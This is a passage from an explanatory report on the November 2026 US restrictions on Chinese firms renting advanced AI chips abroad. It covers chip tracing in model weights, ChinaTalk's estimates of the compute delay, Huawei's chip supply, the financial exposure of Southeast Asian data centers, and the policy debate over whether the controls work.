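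The traces identify the chip that created the starting values, but a developer could have moved the model to other chips afterwards. Bloomberg's report that Moonshot used H200s could therefore be true even if DePue is right about Kimi K3. The method also works only on models whose weights are public, and it can't distinguish an H100 from an H200 or an H800. Outside confirmation is limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. Soha reports that the code he published in November had data for only five sets of weights, and none for two of the six models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips.

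DePue doesn't claim to know where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data center outside China, in which case the companies didn't necessarily break the law. For Kimi K3, the traces fit Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had GB300s, but they don't support his claim about Thailand.

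DeepSeek's case shows why the chips' location matters. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its own data center in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official gave no public proof. If the claim is true, someone probably broke US export rules to get the chips there. If DeepSeek instead rented the same chips in Johor, it may have done nothing illegal. The traces in the model's weights would be the same in either case.

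## What restrictions change about where models are trained

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully train on Blackwell chips by renting them in Johor. Large rentals now need a US license, so such developers may have to train later, somewhere else, or both. ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay depends mostly on how much of the renting stops.

### ChinaTalk's model of the delay

ChinaTalk measures the November rule's effect in "months of compute delay", which is how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of computing power than they would have without the rule. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad.

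The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on three inputs: scope, the approval rate and leakage. Scope is the share of Chinese rentals that the rule legally covers. The approval rate is the share that BIS licenses anyway, and leakage is the share that continues without a license. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves 30% of that, and a quarter of the rest leaks:

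0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50

According to ChinaTalk, each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds slightly over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would mean a delay of five or six months. If BIS approved 80% of the covered rentals instead of 30%, the delay would be only about a month and a half. These percentages are invented, but they show why ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to this unknown.

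A rough calculation gives a similar but smaller delay. If China lost the third of its frontier compute that it rents, it would have to increase the remainder by half to get back to where it was. If its total doubles every year, that would take about seven months:

12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.5) ≈ 7

ChinaTalk's figure implies more than ten months if all renting stopped. The difference is reasonable if rented chips would have grown as a share of China's compute by 2028, as IFP expected before the rule.

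Scope is the best understood of the three inputs. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the visible rented frontier compute, although a generous reading of the exception for recommender systems could exclude a lot of it. BIS expects about a hundred more license applications a year and hasn't said how it will decide them. Leakage is hard to estimate because one intermediary can be very large. Megaspeed, which denies breaking the law, was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia, enough for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

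### Why models may be delayed less than chips

ChinaTalk's model covers only computing power, and it expects the gap in AI capabilities to be narrower than the gap in computing power. A developer that is behind can copy published methods and avoid repeating other companies' failed experiments. It might also obtain stolen weights or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

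American developers say Chinese companies are already distilling their models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

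Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the refinement that produces updates between major releases. Flagship models depend on pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes far more computing power. Chan therefore expects limits on renting to affect flagship models most.

A developer can also keep training its next model by diverting chips from serving users. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and that people familiar with the company say it is giving priority to training. A company can't do this indefinitely, because it needs paying customers, and even a distilled model requires chips to serve them.

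The delays reported so far are weak evidence of the rule's effect. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late, and one of Reuters' sources said the restrictions could push it into 2027. But the rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly explain why the model wasn't ready that month. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, but only if it lost all its overseas compute. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that chip shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, when renting abroad was still lawful.

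### What companies and officials have done so far

The largest known cancellation, of Tencent's chip lease from Oracle, came before the rule. The five-year, $7 billion lease was for about 100,000 chips at several data centers in Southeast Asia, and Tencent was to pay about 30% in advance, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Tom's Hardware calculated a price of about $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly a third less than the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100 on a one-year contract. The comparison is rough because neither company has said which chips the deal covered.

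On November 4 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled its lease of chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. It also reported that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its questions, according to The Business Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent*. If the report is right, officials in both countries opposed a deal that the published US rules allowed. ByteDance and Alibaba kept their large contracts with American providers.

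BIS had also kept Chinese companies from putting their own chips in the region by returning ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s without action. Renting was the obvious alternative for both companies until the rule restricted that too.

After BIS published the rule, some companies acted well before the February 17 deadline. Moonshot canceled a $150 million lease of B300 chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals, according to The Information, as cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's planned cluster, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprinted Financial Times report.

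The same report says Nvidia stopped Dell, Supermicro and other server makers from shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who couldn't say whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) calls the halt temporary and cites a person who said there was a way to release the shipments later but gave no date. The reported halt goes further than the rule, which lets an American company import chips without a license if the supplier files reports.

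No license for serving Chinese tenants had become public by early December. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply. On December 1 BIS issued guidance that repeated the February deadline and promised case-by-case review. In the main enforcement action so far, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, citing the risk of diversion rather than the new limits on renting.

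### Where the training could go

There are too few Chinese-made chips to replace the ones Chinese developers rent. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Even if each matched an H100, together they would provide less than two-thirds of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China rents for frontier work. Chinese companies already want more of these chips than Huawei can make.

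According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears in a leaked transcript telling investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

Quality is also a problem. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If V5 succeeds, it will be much better evidence of the chips' quality than Huawei's specifications. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

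The November rule may also reduce the supply of chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. TSMC and Samsung can no longer clear these orders themselves and need US approval for chips above a performance threshold. Both have paused some shipments to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Baidu, according to the Financial Times. ChinaTalk's model doesn't include this effect, so the rule as a whole could cause a longer delay than the model estimates.

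In theory, Nvidia's H200 is the best substitute for rented chips. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Together, the approved chips would have almost three-quarters of the computing power of the rented chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a Chinese developer could build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American Blackwell cluster for about 50% more.

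Far fewer chips have arrived. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. China's economic planning agency approves every purchase and makes the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

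Deliveries then seem to have increased. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months through October, which would be about 70,000 chips at the H100's release price. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, even licensed ones.

If the sales resume, exporters must certify that shipments to China won't exceed half of comparable shipments to American users, and buyers must prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the draft conditions, according to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) notes that it isn't clear whether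 the Commerce Department adopted any of them. The department says it routinely discusses conditions with license applicants.

Moving to another foreign country doesn't avoid the rule, because the limit on Chinese tenants applies there too. According to The Business Times, the French bank Natixis says that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland could be affected. Whether the rule affects the Finnish sites depends on how many advanced chips they hold.

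Oddly, the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were exploring the use of American and European data centers through local companies without obvious ties to China. The insiders called this risky and said it would be hard to find clusters big enough to train new models. American cloud companies may also be reluctant to take a large Chinese tenant openly after what happened to Oracle's deal.

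Chinese developers are unlikely to get around the restrictions by training models in the Gulf. Even approved companies such as G42 need a license to rent them more than the threshold amount of computing power, and the customers that G42 and Humain have named are mostly American. Humain's customer Nebius is worth watching because it is a cloud company that will presumably rent its chips to others.

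American developers might also move some of their work out of Southeast Asia. Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, plans two data centers in Malaysia for OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. Indian Defense News points out that a long halt in shipments could disrupt these plans. Firmus's American tenants don't exempt it from the country licenses, because the exemption depends on where the chip buyer is headquartered.

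### Who pays in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian data center companies have borrowed heavily, and many depend on Chinese tenants. Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) for the region's data centers since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Natixis couldn't identify the other lenders.

A B200 cluster financed mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, according to a cost model that Natixis cites. If a tenant using a quarter of a full cluster's chips left, the owner would lose money until it found a replacement. The owner would also need a license to rent a large share of those chips to another Chinese company.

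The banks are in much less danger. Market estimates put data centers at only 3% to 5% of lending even at Singapore's three biggest banks, so Natixis expects slower lending rather than a banking crisis. The operators' owners have more to lose. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and were considering selling all four in 2026. Natixis expects buyers to pay less for operators with Chinese anchor tenants. DayOne, which depends heavily on one customer, has delayed its stock market listing.

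Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, gives a bleaker forecast. A stranded asset is an investment that stops earning money long before its owner expected. Wong cites a Bloomberg report that global banks have frozen billions of dollars in Asian data center loans tied to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. He calls this and Nvidia's reported halt a "coordinated pincer movement", but lenders and suppliers could have acted independently, since both had good reason to wait for clearer instructions from BIS.

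His warning applies more to some assets than others. Natixis finds that 84% of the region's data centers are co-location sites, where customers install their own servers. A landlord with a grid connection in Johor may eventually find another customer, and Natixis expects American cloud companies to gain from the change. A cloud company that borrowed to buy chips has less time, because chips lose value every year. But the landlord also needs tenants who can get chips, so a long halt by Nvidia would make the space much harder to fill.

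Governments in South-east Asia had hoped to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* describes their professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal to investors. In 2026 the United States became Malaysia's largest export market, while China remains its largest trading partner overall. Ko writes that Malaysia intends to ban dealings with companies on the US blacklist but keep Chinese investment.

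That policy won't satisfy the November rule, which covers Chinese developers whether or not they are on a blacklist. Malaysia could keep its factories, ports and ordinary Chinese-owned data centers without much trouble, but its largest AI sites will need either American licenses or different tenants.

### Whether the restrictions work

Supporters think the rule will be powerful if BIS enforces it. ChinaTalk writes that it will significantly change the course of Chinese AI, and Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects it to end most remote access by Chinese developers. The canceled leases and frozen loans suggest that companies take the rule seriously, but they don't show what will happen after February, when BIS has to decide which tenants may stay. ChinaTalk became less sure of enforcement a week after BIS issued the rule, when President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating its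 chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Opponents of the restrictions, including Jensen Huang, argue that it is better to keep China dependent on American chips than to make it build its own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports the concern that controls could encourage Chinese self-sufficiency, but adds that Chinese policy already aims for it. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the report's point. When the United States offered China a better chip than any Chinese company could make, Chinese officials limited how many could enter the mainland.

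The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, with or without American competition. Chinese chipmakers are short of production equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass-producing HBM2, an older generation of this memory, in 2024, with uncertain yields. The rule gives Huawei more willing customers but no extra equipment, so Huawei can't increase production much in the short term.

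The opponents' case is stronger over the longer term. If Nvidia chips are unavailable, the best Chinese engineers have to make Huawei's chips work for training, and the software they write will make the next model easier to train. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks the rule could speed up China's chip program for similar reasons, though she expects progress to take a while. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

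Operators outside China also have few alternatives to American chips. Huawei can't meet DeepSeek's needs, so it is unlikely to be able to supply Malaysia in large numbers. That could change if Chinese production grows, and operators whose shipments were stopped without explanation will then be more interested in a second supplier.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two possible American policies by how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies. Under the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies keep renting computing power, but through the big American cloud providers. Under the second, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

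| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | In 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. But if enforcement is what makes Chinese production succeed, the choice is between looser enforcement with weak Chinese production and strict enforcement with strong Chinese production. The US lead in 2030 is then five times in both cases, though strict enforcement still gives a much larger lead in 2027. Opponents would therefore have to show that the rule increases Chinese production by a very large amount, and the evidence so far doesn't support an effect of that size.

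Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Chinese companies would then have a strong incentive to develop their own chips, and they might still get enough computing power from rented and smuggled chips to shrink the American lead. Rhodium also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government prevents chip smuggling and unregulated renting.

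The value of a lead depends on what the United States does with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they are ahead, which is a reason to want every extra month of lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.
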